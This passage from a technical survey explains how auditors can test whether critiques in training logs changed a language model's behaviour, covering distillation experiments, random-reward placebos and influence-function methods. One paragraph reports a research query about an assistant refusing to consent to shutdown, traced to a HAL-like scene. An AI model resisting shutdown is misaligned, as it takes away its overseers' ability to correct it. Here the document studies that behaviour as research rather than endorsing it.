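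An auditor can also change the answers. *RewardExplainer* (2026) takes a feature that supposedly explains a reward model's preference, adds it to the lower-scoring answer or removes it from the higher-scoring one, and computes the scores again. This test would suit an example from Lai and colleagues, in which a user describes a presentation that went terribly and the reward model prefers the sympathetic reply, but its critique lists the reply's bullet points as the reason. If turning the bullets into a paragraph lowers the score, the bullets contributed to it. If deleting the sentence about bullets from the critique also leaves the label unchanged, the critique correctly named a cause of the preference but was not itself a cause.

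## Testing whether the critique's content changed what the model learned

In the context route, a critique can affect the weights even if every answer in the training set stays the same. Rerunning the reviser won't reveal this effect. The auditor has to train several copies of the model on the same questions and answers, vary only the critiques, and compare the results.

### How a critique in the context affects training

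Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, trained models this way. A small model, the student, answers a question. A larger model, the teacher, writes a critique of the answer and then a refined answer, with the critique in view. The student then learns to produce the refined answer from everything that came before it. The loss is

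L(θ) = E[−log p_θ(ŷ | x, y′, c)]

where x is the question, y′ the student's first answer, c the critique, ŷ the refined answer, and E an average over the training examples. After training, the student gets only the question.

The critique changes how much the student learns from each refined answer. Suppose a critique of the ibuprofen answer mentions kidney disease. With that critique in the context, the student already assigns a fairly high probability to a kidney warning, so the loss on the warning is small and the weights move less. On 500 mathematics problems, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues found that the gradient was about a quarter smaller with the critique than without it.

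This could make training with critiques less effective. The student might learn to add a warning only when a critique prompts it to, and it won't have a critique when it answers users' questions. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues instead expect the student to learn to recognize whatever in the question tends to cause errors. They offer this as an intuition, not a proof, so we need an experiment to settle the question.

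### Same answers, different critiques

Their cleanest experiment used about 10,000 problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the student. They built three training sets with identical problems, student answers and refined answers, and varied only the critiques. One set had matched critiques, another had shuffled critiques taken from unrelated problems, and the third used the same generic critique throughout: "The answer is incorrect. Please review and provide a corrected solution." They trained the student on each set with three seeds and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage solved, with the standard deviation across seeds.

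| Critique during training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 55.5 ± 0.6 | 31.7 ± 1.4 | 12.2 ± 1.9 | 85.5 ± 0.2 |
| Generic | 54.0 ± 0.4 | 26.7 ± 1.4 | 7.8 ± 1.9 | 85.7 ± 0.1 |
| Shuffled | 53.3 ± 0.5 | 18.3 ± 1.7 | 6.7 ± 0.0 | 85.6 ± 0.1 |
| Student before training | 50.6 | 22.5 | 3.3 | 85.3 |

Matched critiques did best on the three harder tests, which is evidence that their content affected what the student learned. But the generic sentence produced 69% of the matched critiques' gain over the untrained student on MATH-500, 46% on AMC23 and about half on AIME24. An auditor who had only the first and last rows would wrongly credit the critiques' content with the whole gain.

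Shuffled critiques did worse than the generic sentence on these tests, and on AMC23 they left the student worse than before training. They are therefore a poor baseline, as they were at the revision step. On AMC23, matched critiques beat shuffled ones by 13.4 points but beat the generic sentence by 5.0, so most of the 13.4-point gap comes from the harm done by the wrong critiques.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the critique made no difference. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues explain that the student was already near its ceiling. However, the student had room to improve, since the teacher in their main experiments scored 96.1, but it improved little with any of the three training sets. GSM8K is therefore not evidence for or against an effect of the critique's content.

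The experiment also doesn't measure part of the critiques' effect. The teacher wrote every refined answer after reading the matched critique, and Kapusuzoglu and colleagues used those same answers in all three training sets. The answers therefore keep any correction the critique prompted, even where the generic sentence replaced the critique itself. In the ibuprofen case, the student would still learn from an answer with a kidney warning. The comparison isolates the effect of having the critique's text in the context. A test that included the critique's effect on the answers would require the teacher to rewrite them after reading each kind of critique.

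### How many problems the gaps represent

AMC23 has 40 problems and AIME24 has 30, so a single problem is worth 2.5 points on one and 3.3 on the other. The gaps look smaller when converted into the average number of problems solved per run:

| Gap | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched over generic | 7.5 problems | 2 problems | 1.3 problems |
| Generic over shuffled | 3.5 problems | 3.3 problems | 0.3 problems |

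One way such a gap could be luck is randomness in training, which the three seeds address. On AMC23, a standard deviation of 1.4 results when two runs solve the same number of problems and the third solves one more or one fewer. A gap of two problems is larger than that, so retraining would probably produce the same ranking on the same 40 problems.

The other is the choice of problems, which more seeds don't address because every run uses the same test. In the case most favorable to the critiques, the student trained on matched critiques solves everything the other student solves plus two more problems. If the two students were equally good, each problem that only one solved would be equally likely to go to either, so two such problems would both go to the same student half the time. AMC23 alone therefore can't show that matched critiques would help on other contest problems. MATH-500 is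 better evidence because it has 500 problems, but matched critiques beat the generic sentence there by only 1.5 points. An auditor should save which problems each run solved, since the comparison depends on the problems where the runs differ.

### A drop of 114 percent

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues also trained a version on the same refined answers with no critique in the context. They report that removing the critiques caused "up to 114% degradation", with the largest drop on AMC23. A score can't fall by more than 100% of itself, so the percentage must be relative to something other than the score with critiques.

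In their main experiment, the student trained with critiques scored 37.5 on AMC23, or 15 of the 40 problems. Suppose the version without critiques solved 7, a score of 17.5. The gap is 20 points, and its size as a percentage depends on the denominator:

(37.5 − 17.5) / 17.5 = 114%

(37.5 − 17.5) / 37.5 = 53%

With 40 problems, 17.5 is the only score that gives 114% when compared with 37.5. The 114% therefore means that 37.5 is 114% higher than 17.5. Equivalently, removing the critiques cut the score by 53%, or eight problems.

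A score of 17.5 would also be five points below the untrained student's. The gap would then combine a benefit from training with critiques and harm from training without them. That harm is plausible because the student still had its own flawed answer in the context but nothing that identified the flaw.

### Do the critiques teach error correction?

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues tested training sets of 25,000 examples with different shares of correct and incorrect student answers. Average scores were 39.9 with an even mix, 38.6 when all the answers were correct, and 36.8 when all were incorrect. The all-incorrect set did worst even though a judge model rated critiques of incorrect answers as more informative (4.36 against 3.71 out of 5). If critiques help by diagnosing errors, that set should have done best, because every critique in it diagnoses one.

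They suggest that the mix teaches the student to tell valid from invalid criticism. Another possible explanation is that the student fails on harder questions, where the teacher's refined answers are also more likely to be wrong. The experiment changed the questions and answers along with the critiques, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

### How self-distillation uses feedback

In self-distillation, the model that sees the feedback teaches the model that doesn't, and both are the same model. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, set it up as follows:

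1. The model answers a question with no feedback in its context.
2. A program, a set of tests or another model produces feedback on the answer.
3. The model processes the question again, now with the feedback, and computes how probable each token of its original answer is. It doesn't write a new answer.
4. The training program compares these probabilities with the ones the model assigns without feedback.
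5. It updates the weights so that the probabilities without feedback move toward the probabilities with feedback.

For a token y_t, the comparison in step 4 is

A_t = log p(y_t | x, f, y_<t) − log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

where f is the feedback and y_<t the part of the answer before the token. A negative A_t means that the token looks worse once the feedback is in the context, and training makes it less likely.

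In one example, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model's code includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With the feedback in the context, most of the answer stays about as probable as before, and the probabilities change mainly for the tokens that set the end of the range. The method also compares the probabilities of likely tokens that the model didn't write. For the ibuprofen answer, it could therefore raise the probability of starting a warning after the dose, even though the original answer has no warning.

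GRPO, by contrast, gives every token in an answer the same value. In the simplest form, this is the answer's reward minus the average reward of all attempts at that question. A critique used to set that reward therefore can't single out the missing warning.

With self-distillation, the auditor can also run a preliminary test that requires no training. Using a saved checkpoint and the original answers, the auditor can recompute A_t with the matched critique, a generic one and a shuffled one. If the values barely differ, the critique's content had little effect on that update, although small differences could still add up over thousands of updates.

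Hübotter and colleagues' results on programming problems suggest that the content of feedback matters. Accuracy after training was 39.9% when the feedback was the output of failed tests, 42.6% when it was a correct solution the model had found in another attempt, and 48.3% with both. The method still beat GRPO when they averaged A_t over each answer, so that all tokens in an answer got the same value, as they do in GRPO. This means its advantage doesn't come only from giving tokens different values.

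But they didn't try a generic message, and the method also does well without critiques. In science and tool-use tasks with no written feedback, they used the model's correct attempts instead and averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. So if a model trained by self-distillation on critiques beats one trained with GRPO, the auditor can't attribute the difference to the critiques.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, use a variant in which the model writes a new answer after the feedback and then trains on that answer without the feedback. The critique affects training through the revision, so the tests at the revision step apply. They also tried ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole exchange of answer, feedback and second answer, which improved the second answers but hardly changed the first. They point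 out that such training would still run if uninformative tokens replaced the feedback, and that the model might learn to ignore the feedback.

### Step-aligned critiques and what else differed

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared kinds of feedback. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 282 mathematics problems and tested it on 30 others, with 12 answers per problem. In one condition, the model with feedback saw a reference solution. In another, it saw a step-by-step critique of the original answer. The baseline was GRPO with a reward for correct final answers.

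| | GRPO | Reference solution | Step-aligned critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | One reward per answer | Token probabilities | Token probabilities |
| Answers per question in training | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Text added to the context | None | A worked solution | A critique by a 32-billion-parameter model that saw the worked solution |
| Best average accuracy | 19.72% | 30.56% | 35.83% |

Step-aligned critiques beat GRPO by 16.11 points, but the two methods differ in every row of the table. The table also leaves out that, during self-distillation, the model with feedback ran in Qwen's thinking mode, which produces longer reasoning, while the model without feedback did not. That difference could produce some of the improvement even if the feedback were empty.

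The comparison with reference solutions, which showed a 5.27-point advantage, is fairer because the training method was the same. The advantage amounts to 19 of 360 test answers. Kara and Ersoy chose the best checkpoint for each condition and measure using the same 30 test problems, which favors whichever condition's scores fluctuate most. By the end of training, the self-distilled models were only about 8 points ahead of GRPO.

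"Critique" is also a loose term for what the critic wrote, which was a complete solution in the model's own style. The critic, a much larger model, copied the correct steps, replaced the first wrong step with a correct one, and continued to the final answer. A reference solution usually takes a different path, so it lowered the probabilities of even the correct steps in the original answer. The critic's step-aligned solution lowered probabilities mostly around the error.

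Kara and Ersoy found that the sign of A_t for a step depended on whether the critic copied that step. If the critic wrote only that a correct answer was correct, without repeating its steps, A_t was negative for those steps, so training would have discouraged them. If the critic quoted a wrong step and then corrected it, A_t was overwhelmingly positive for that step, so training would have reinforced the error. They suspect that the model tends to repeat text already in its context.

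A critique log entry that quotes a mistake and clearly explains why it is wrong may have made the mistake more likely. An auditor can determine which way the critique pushed the model by computing A_t, but not by reading the critique.

A model that learns to write critiques can also carry their form over into its answers. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues compared their method with critique fine-tuning and found that the model trained on critiques ended ordinary answers with a verdict such as "Conclusion: right". Its score on an instruction-following test fell from 76.9 to 55.6. The critiques clearly changed the model's behavior, but by teaching it their format.

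### Improvement from random rewards

Medical trials give some patients a placebo because people often improve without an active drug. Similarly, some language models trained with reinforcement learning got better at mathematics when their rewards had nothing to do with whether their answers were correct. Even random rewards could help. Rulin Shao and coworkers first reported this in 2025, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the finding.

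Random rewards make a good placebo because it is possible to prove that they contain no information about correctness. Let R be the reward for an answer, C whether the answer is correct, X the question, and H everything that has happened in training so far. If a coin toss decides each reward, then

I(R; C | H, X) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. Mao and colleagues also prove something stronger. Imagine two training runs with the same coin tosses and the same random choices of tokens, but different answer keys. No step in training uses the key, so the two runs produce the same model. Whatever the model gains, it can't have learned it from the rewards.

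One proposed explanation for the gains is contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining and random rewards brought out the memorized answers. Mao and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems from templates and still found gains, so memorized answers can't be the whole explanation. Shao and coworkers suspected clipping, a limit on how much one update can change a token's probability, because it may favor answers the model was already likely to give. Others disputed this and argued that accurate models produce fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

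To test the argument about accuracy, Mao and colleagues used two checkpoints of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter open model. One was from the end of the first stage of pretraining, and the other was from slightly later, after the developers had switched to more curated data. Both checkpoints were trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, so accidental rewards affected them equally. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. When the earlier checkpoint had written them, the later one gained 4.5 points and the earlier one gained 0.6. The outcome therefore depends on what the model can already do as well as on which answers are rewarded.

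They then took a checkpoint that scored 20.5% and replaced each training question with random tokens, but kept the surrounding instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. When they replaced the instruction as well, every evaluation in 32 runs stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model could improve without real questions or meaningful rewards, as long as the prompt indicated the kind of task.

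The large gains come from the best runs, and many runs got worse. Random rewards don't push the model in any particular direction on average, but any single run still drifts. At the checkpoint with the largest average gain, four of eight runs rose from 13.5% to between 59.0% and 77.5%, while the other four ended between 2.5% and 17.5%. Across 12 checkpoints from this stage, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

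Some of the improvement may also reflect how the models ended their answers. The scoring program accepted answers in several formats and otherwise took the last number in the response. Fifteen of the random-reward runs scored at least 50% under this method. When Mao and colleagues accepted only the answer format specified in the prompt, all 15 fell below 50%, and 11 scored zero. Some checkpoints tended to answer a question and then invent another, so the program took a number from the wrong place. For one untrained checkpoint of a newer model, ignoring everything after the first answer raised the score from 15.5% to 53%, so a model could gain a lot on such a test by learning to stop after its first answer.

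### A placebo for critiques

These experiments support the general rule that an improvement after feedback is not evidence that the model used the feedback's content. The auditor needs a comparison run with feedback that lacks the content in question, and has to report all runs, because picking the best of eight uses the answer key even if training didn't.

A shuffled critique is a weaker placebo than a random reward because it may still contain useful general advice, even though it was written for a different answer. Suppose most critiques in the ibuprofen log are about missing caveats. After shuffling, most answers will still have a critique about missing caveats, and the model may learn to hedge just as much. The auditor would then wrongly conclude that the critiques' content didn't matter. To avoid this, the auditor should swap in critiques about a different problem, such as length, and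 also include a generic critique.

In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a different control. They trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on documents preceded by critiques of them, and in another run replaced the critiques with labels from "low" to "high" that summarized their verdicts. Average scores on eight benchmarks were 49.6 for ordinary training, 53.1 with labels and 55.7 with critiques. The labels therefore produced 3.5 of the 6.1 points gained with critiques, or 57%.

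The other 2.6 points come almost entirely from one benchmark, GSM8K, whose training problems were in the training data. Critiques scored 18.3 points higher than labels on it but 5.1 points lower on a harder mathematics test. Without GSM8K, the average advantage of critiques is about 0.4 points. Critiques are also longer and more varied than labels, and the main experiments include no shuffled critiques, so even the gain on GSM8K may not depend on the critiques' comments on each document.

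## Estimating the effect of training examples with influence functions

Retraining a model without the ibuprofen entry would show what the entry contributed, but doing this for every entry in a large log would take too much compute. An influence function uses the already trained model to estimate what retraining would show. Statisticians devised the method in the 1970s to study how sensitive an estimate is to individual data points, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) introduced it to deep learning. The standard method scores whole training examples. It must be modified to score a critique, because in the revision route no training example contains the critique.

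### Reweighting one example

Suppose training has found the weights θ̂ that minimize the average loss over n examples:

J(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(z_i; θ)

At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so ∇J(θ̂) = 0. Now give one example, z, a little extra weight ε. The quantity to minimize becomes J(θ) + ε ℓ(z; θ), and the minimum shifts to a new point, θ(ε), where the slope is again zero:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z; θ(ε)) = 0

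This holds for every small ε, so the left side doesn't change as ε changes, and its derivative with respect to ε must also be zero. At ε = 0, that gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇ℓ(z; θ̂) = 0

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of J. It describes the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast the slope changes as the weights move. Solving for dθ/dε and applying the chain rule to a behavior B gives

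dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ̂)

dB/dε = −∇B(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ̂)

The ᵀ indicates that the product of the three terms is a single number. Each example already has weight 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The estimated contribution of z to the behavior is therefore

I(z) = −(1/n) ∇Bᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

A positive value means that having z in the training set raised B.

The formula resembles the one for a single training step, −η⟨∇B, ∇ℓ(z)⟩, but H⁻¹ replaces the step size η and takes the rest of the training data into account. If the loss curves 100 times more sharply in one direction than in another, the same push from z moves the weights one-hundredth as far in the sharply curved direction. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points.

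The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, that H is invertible, and that the change in the training example's weight is small enough for its effect to be approximately linear.

### A mean of five numbers

The estimate can be checked by hand when the model fits a mean. The data are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the model has a single weight θ, and the loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, which is 4. The curvature H is 1, and the gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so dθ/dε = 6. Removing 10 means ε = −1/5, so the estimated change in the mean is −1.2. The mean of the other four numbers is 2.5, so the actual change is −1.5.

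The estimate is too small because removing a number also removes its share of the curvature. The remaining four resist only four-fifths as much as the formula assumes. The exact solution is

θ(ε) − 4 = 6ε / (1 + ε)

At ε = −1/5 this is −1.2 / 0.8 = −1.5. The influence function uses only the slope of this curve at ε = 0, so it leaves out the division by 0.8.

Now replace 10 with 5 instead of removing it. The gradient is −1 for 5 and −6 for 10, a difference of 5. The estimated change is −(1/5) × 5 = −1.0, and the true mean does fall from 4 to 3. This estimate is exact because 5 adds the same curvature that 10 took away. H stays at 1, and θ moves in a straight line as the weight shifts from one number to the other. (The example also works as a test of an auditor's code. The sentence after Koh and Liang's replacement formula has a stray minus sign, and copying it would give +1.0.)

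Estimates of the effect of replacing examples aren't exact in a neural network, because different texts contribute different curvature. Replacement still has an advantage over removal when an auditor wants to estimate the effect of many entries at once. If we remove a fraction f of a list of numbers, the estimated change in the mean is only 1 − f times the true change. The error is negligible for one number in 10,000. But about 73% of the fine-tuning examples in Constitutional AI were revisions, and removing that share of a list would give an estimate of just 27% of the true change. If we replaced the same numbers instead, the estimate would be exact. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) shows more generally that removing a group can move the optimum a long way, and adds a second-order term to correct for it. In linear models, this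 term brought the estimates closer to the true effects.

### Curvature in a large network

Large language models violate the first two assumptions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) explains that many settings of the weights can fit the training data equally well, in which case H has no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so it may curve downward in some directions.

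Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation of H with no negative curvature, and λ is a small positive number, called the damping, that adds a little curvature in every direction. G + λI always has an inverse, but with it the calculation estimates where the finished model's weights would go if someone lowered the loss on z while keeping both the weights and the predictions on the training data close to what they were. It no longer estimates where retraining would end up. The next section, "Checking influence estimates in large language models", covers how well the estimate matches real retraining.

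The matrix is also enormous. For a model with 8 billion weights, it has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues adapted to language models, reduces it in four steps:

1. Treat the layers as independent, so that the matrix splits into one block per layer.
2. Within a layer, the gradient combines the layer's inputs with the gradient at its outputs. Assume that the two vary independently. The block then factors into one matrix for the inputs and one for the outputs. For a layer with 4,000 of each, this replaces 256 trillion entries with 32 million.
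3. Take the directions (eigenvectors) that the two small matrices define, and measure the curvature along each one directly. This corrects some of the error from step 2.
4. Add λ to each of these curvatures. Inverting the matrix now only requires dividing by them.

An auditor needs to fit this approximation only once per model. For each behavior, the auditor multiplies the inverse by ∇B, then takes the dot product of the result with each candidate example's gradient. Grosse and colleagues ran the method on models with up to 52 billion parameters. Their main remaining bottleneck was computing the candidates' gradients, since doing so for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining. This matters less to an auditor because a critique log is much smaller.

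One of their queries was a dialogue in which an assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts had little in common with the dialogue except short strings of words. For the largest model, the most influential text shared few words with the dialogue, but it was a scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. An auditor who searches the log only for entries that mention antihistamines could therefore miss the ibuprofen entry. But Grosse and colleagues studied only pretrained models, and only the weights in one kind of layer, so their findings are not direct evidence about fine-tuning on critiques.

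### Adding up the training steps

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn. In its ideal form, this method estimates the influence of a training example z by adding up the change in the behavior at every training step that used z. Summed over all the training examples, these influences equal the total change from the start of training to the end, which fits the definition of a behavior change as a difference between before and after. TracIn doesn't use curvature or assume that training reached a minimum.

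Recording every step is impractical, so the usable version adds up gradient products at saved checkpoints:

TracIn(z) = −Σ_k η_k ⟨∇B(θ_k), ∇ℓ(z; θ_k)⟩

where θ_k are the weights at checkpoint k and η_k the step size around that time. Garima and colleagues argue that this treats near-duplicates better than deletion does, because TracIn can credit each copy for the steps in which it moved the model.

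The choice of checkpoints affects TracIn's accuracy. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step version than the last checkpoint did, because gradients shrink once the loss flattens out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also warns that using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy. The formula assumes plain gradient descent, so the derivation changes for optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight. TracIn is still used, including in reinforcement learning, where *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies it to language model training.

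Leaving out curvature can change which examples look important. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, compared influence functions with plain gradient products on a 1-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 8,500 pairs of summaries. They computed curvature only for a small set of added weights, 0.12% of the total, to keep the calculation manageable. The two methods largely agreed on which examples most harmed the model's accuracy, but they agreed little more than chance would predict on which examples helped it most. An auditor who lists the most influential critiques should therefore say which method produced the list, and preferably try both.

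An outside auditor may have only the final model, with no checkpoints or training code. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) shows that in this case gradient methods approximate the effect of further training. Methods that don't use curvature sometimes approximated it well, but became less accurate as the further training got longer. Influence functions were more stable but, to the researchers' surprise, less accurate. With only the final weights, the auditor can estimate how sensitive the model is now to the ibuprofen revision, which is different from how much the revision changed the model during training.

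### Shrinking the gradients

Another approach is to make the gradients so short that the curvature matrix becomes small enough to invert directly. TRAK, from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, first approximates the model's output as a linear function of its weights, so that a gradient represents each example. It then multiplies every gradient by a random matrix. This can shorten a list of billions of numbers to thousands while roughly preserving the products between lists. In simplified form, the score is

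TRAK(z) = φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) (1 − p_z)

where φ(q) is the shortened gradient of the output under study, φ(z) that of the training example, and Φ the table of all the training examples' shortened gradients. The last factor is small if the model already assigns the example's correct answer a high probability, p_z. Park and colleagues average the parts of this score over several models trained on random subsets of the data, because runs with different seeds behave differently. Checkpoints from a single run are a cheaper substitute.

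*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyzes the error from each step of TRAK. The linear approximation adds substantial error, but the scores can still separate highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Shortening the gradients too much can destroy that separation. The proofs cover models with fewer weights than training examples, but a large language model usually has more weights than fine-tuning examples.

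### Activations and probes

Some methods work with activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, instead of with the gradients of its weights. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start with a direction v in the activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can supply this direction. Their full method puts the gradient of the activation along v into the influence function in place of ∇B. By treating the curvature as uniform and making further approximations, they arrive at a much cheaper score:

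projection difference = vᵀ [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here a(x, y) is the activation for the prompt with the training answer, and a(x, y′) is the activation for the prompt with the model's own answer. The score is high if the training answer shows more of the trait than the model's own.

For 1,000 examples, ordinary influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to fit the curvature. The projection difference took 142 seconds, and using only a(x, y), without generating the model's own answer, took 57. These faster scores ranked examples differently from influence functions and became less reliable when the training topic was far from the behavior. An auditor can use them for a first pass through a large log, then check the top entries with a method that uses gradients.

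*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) joins the activation at the end of the prompt to the gradient of the activation at the first token of the answer, then compares the results for training and test examples by cosine similarity. The method could be a poor fit for critiques. Two revisions of the ibuprofen answer share the same prompt, and both may open with the same dose. If the method uses the model's last layer, as it sometimes does, the first token's gradient doesn't depend on a warning several sentences later. The revisions would then get nearly identical scores even if only one has a warning.

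### Influence on preference data

In the score route, the training example is a comparison between two answers. A reward model r usually trains on the loss

ℓ = −log σ(Δ), with Δ = r(chosen) − r(rejected)

where σ converts the difference in reward into a probability. Its gradient is

∇ℓ = −(1 − σ(Δ)) [∇r(chosen) − ∇r(rejected)]

The influence of a pair therefore depends on how its two answers differ. If both answers give the same dose, much of the dose's contribution cancels. A pair that the model already ranks with confidence has little influence, because 1 − σ(Δ) is close to zero. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same structure for DPO, which trains the language model directly on such pairs. The paper also finds that a pair can help one model and harm another, so an auditor can't assume that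 scores from a small stand-in model apply to the model under audit.

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the method by deliberately mislabeling training data. They flipped 6.56% of the labels in 15,000 preference pairs from a dataset released by Anthropic to favor longer answers. In a separate experiment, they flipped 4.17% to favor sycophantic answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each set and looked for the pairs that most increased its loss on a validation set without the bias.

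The scores detected the flipped labels with an AUC of 0.8 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. AUC is the chance that a random flipped pair scores higher than a random unflipped one, so guessing would give 0.5. Other detectors that ranked the pairs reached about 0.6. Min and colleagues then applied the length test to the original labels. Human annotators judged 47 of the 100 highest-scoring pairs to be mislabeled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs.

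This is good evidence that influence scores can help an auditor find suspicious labels. However, the annotators agreed with the original label for 38 of the 100 flagged pairs and called another 15 ties, so a high score doesn't establish that a label is wrong. The scores also measure influence on the reward model, not on an assistant trained with its rewards. The section "Checking attribution in reinforcement learning" covers that further stage of training.

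### From the revision's influence to the critique's

In the revision route, ∇ℓ(z) depends only on the prompt and the revision, so I(z) includes the effect of any warning the reviser would have added even without the critique.

To isolate the critique, the auditor has to compare two revisions. Let z_c be the prompt with the revision made with the critique, and z_0 the prompt with the revision that the same reviser writes without it. Shifting weight ε from z_c to z_0 changes the quantity to minimize to

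J(θ) + ε ℓ(z_0; θ) − ε ℓ(z_c; θ)

The same steps as before give

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ [∇ℓ(z_0) − ∇ℓ(z_c)]

Setting ε to 1/n completes the swap. The critique's effect, C, is the behavior of the actual model minus the behavior of the model trained on z_0 instead:

C = −(1/n) ∇Bᵀ H⁻¹ [∇ℓ(z_c) − ∇ℓ(z_0)] = I(z_c) − I(z_0)

If the reviser writes the same text either way, C is zero, however influential the revision is. Koh and Liang derived the replacement formula for changes to inputs and labels. They note that it works for text because it gradually shifts weight between training examples, so the words themselves don't have to change gradually. They didn't apply the formula to critiques, and none of the experiments above tests it on critiques.

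As in the tests of the reviser, the auditor needs several revisions made with the critique and several made without it. In the earlier example, 90% of revisions made with the critique contain a warning, compared with 70% of those made without it. Suppose a revision with a warning has an influence of 3 on hedging, in arbitrary units, and a revision without one has an influence of 0. The average influence is then 2.7 with the critique and 2.1 without it, so the critique's average effect is 0.6. A standard influence function would give the logged revision, which contains a warning, a score of 3, five times the critique's average effect.

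The same idea works for the other routes, but the replacement differs:

| Route | Example in the training set | Replacement | What the auditor must generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | Prompt and revision | Same prompt, revision written without the critique | Several new revisions per entry |
| Score | Two answers and the label that followed the critique | Same answers, label computed without the critique | New label probabilities |
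| Context | Critique in the context, answer as the target | Generic critique in the context, same answer | Nothing beyond the generic sentence |
| Imitation | Critique as the target | Generic critique as the target | Nothing beyond the generic sentence |

For the score route, the formula simplifies. Let p be the label's probability that the hedged answer is better, and Δ the reward model's score for the hedged answer minus its score for the bald one. The loss is −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ), and its gradient is (σ(Δ) − p)∇Δ. When we subtract the gradient without the critique from the gradient with it, σ(Δ) cancels, which leaves

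C = (1/n) (p_c − p_0) ∇Bᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Δ

The critique's effect is proportional to how far it moved the label. In the earlier invented example, the probability was 85% with filler text and 97% with the logged critique, so the critique's effect was 12% of that of a complete reversal from 0 to 1. With the clamp from Constitutional AI, the effect would be exactly zero.

In the revision route, the auditor may also have to regenerate what came after the critique. Testing a first-round critique from Constitutional AI requires rerunning the later rounds from the new first revision and adding up the four differences. If the developers filtered revisions, some of the new ones may fail the filter. Those entries would have no counterfactual training example, so C becomes I(z_c).

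Another difficulty is that the final model has trained on z_c but not on z_0. After several passes over the data, the model may have learned the logged revision so well that its gradient is close to zero, and C would then mostly reflect the unseen revision. An auditor with a checkpoint from before the model reached the entry can compute the TracIn version there, using the difference between the two gradients. Garima and colleagues explain that TracIn can score an example outside the training set by estimating the influence it would have had if the model had trained on it at the checkpoints used.

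Two of the cheaper methods also adapt to this comparison. With random projections, the auditor should use the same random matrix for both revisions, so that errors from the text they share largely cancel. With a probe, the revision written without the critique can take the place of the model's own answer in Kowal and colleagues' formula:

vᵀ [a(x, y_c) − a(x, y_0)]

This requires no gradients, so an auditor could use it to find the entries where the critique most increased hedging in the revision. It doesn't estimate how training on those revisions changed the model. The section "Retraining without the critiqued examples" describes direct tests of that effect.

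### Turning a behavior into a measurable target

All the gradient formulas use ∇B, so the behavior has to be measured as a number that changes smoothly with the weights. A count of hedged answers doesn't change smoothly, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count for a fixed set of sampled answers the same and occasionally makes it jump.

Grosse and colleagues used the log-probability of one chosen answer to one prompt. To study hedging, the auditor could use the log-probability of "ask a pharmacist first if you have kidney disease" after a question about antihistamines. This is easy to compute, but the score depends on that exact wording. Kowal and colleagues illustrate the risk with an answer about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Standard influence functions traced the answer to training data about legal terms and tax relief, while the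 version with a probe direction traced it to material on criminality and conspiracy theories. An auditor who used the pharmacist sentence might likewise find entries about pharmacies instead of entries that taught the model to hedge.

A contrast reduces this problem:

B = log p(hedged answer | q) − log p(bald answer | q)

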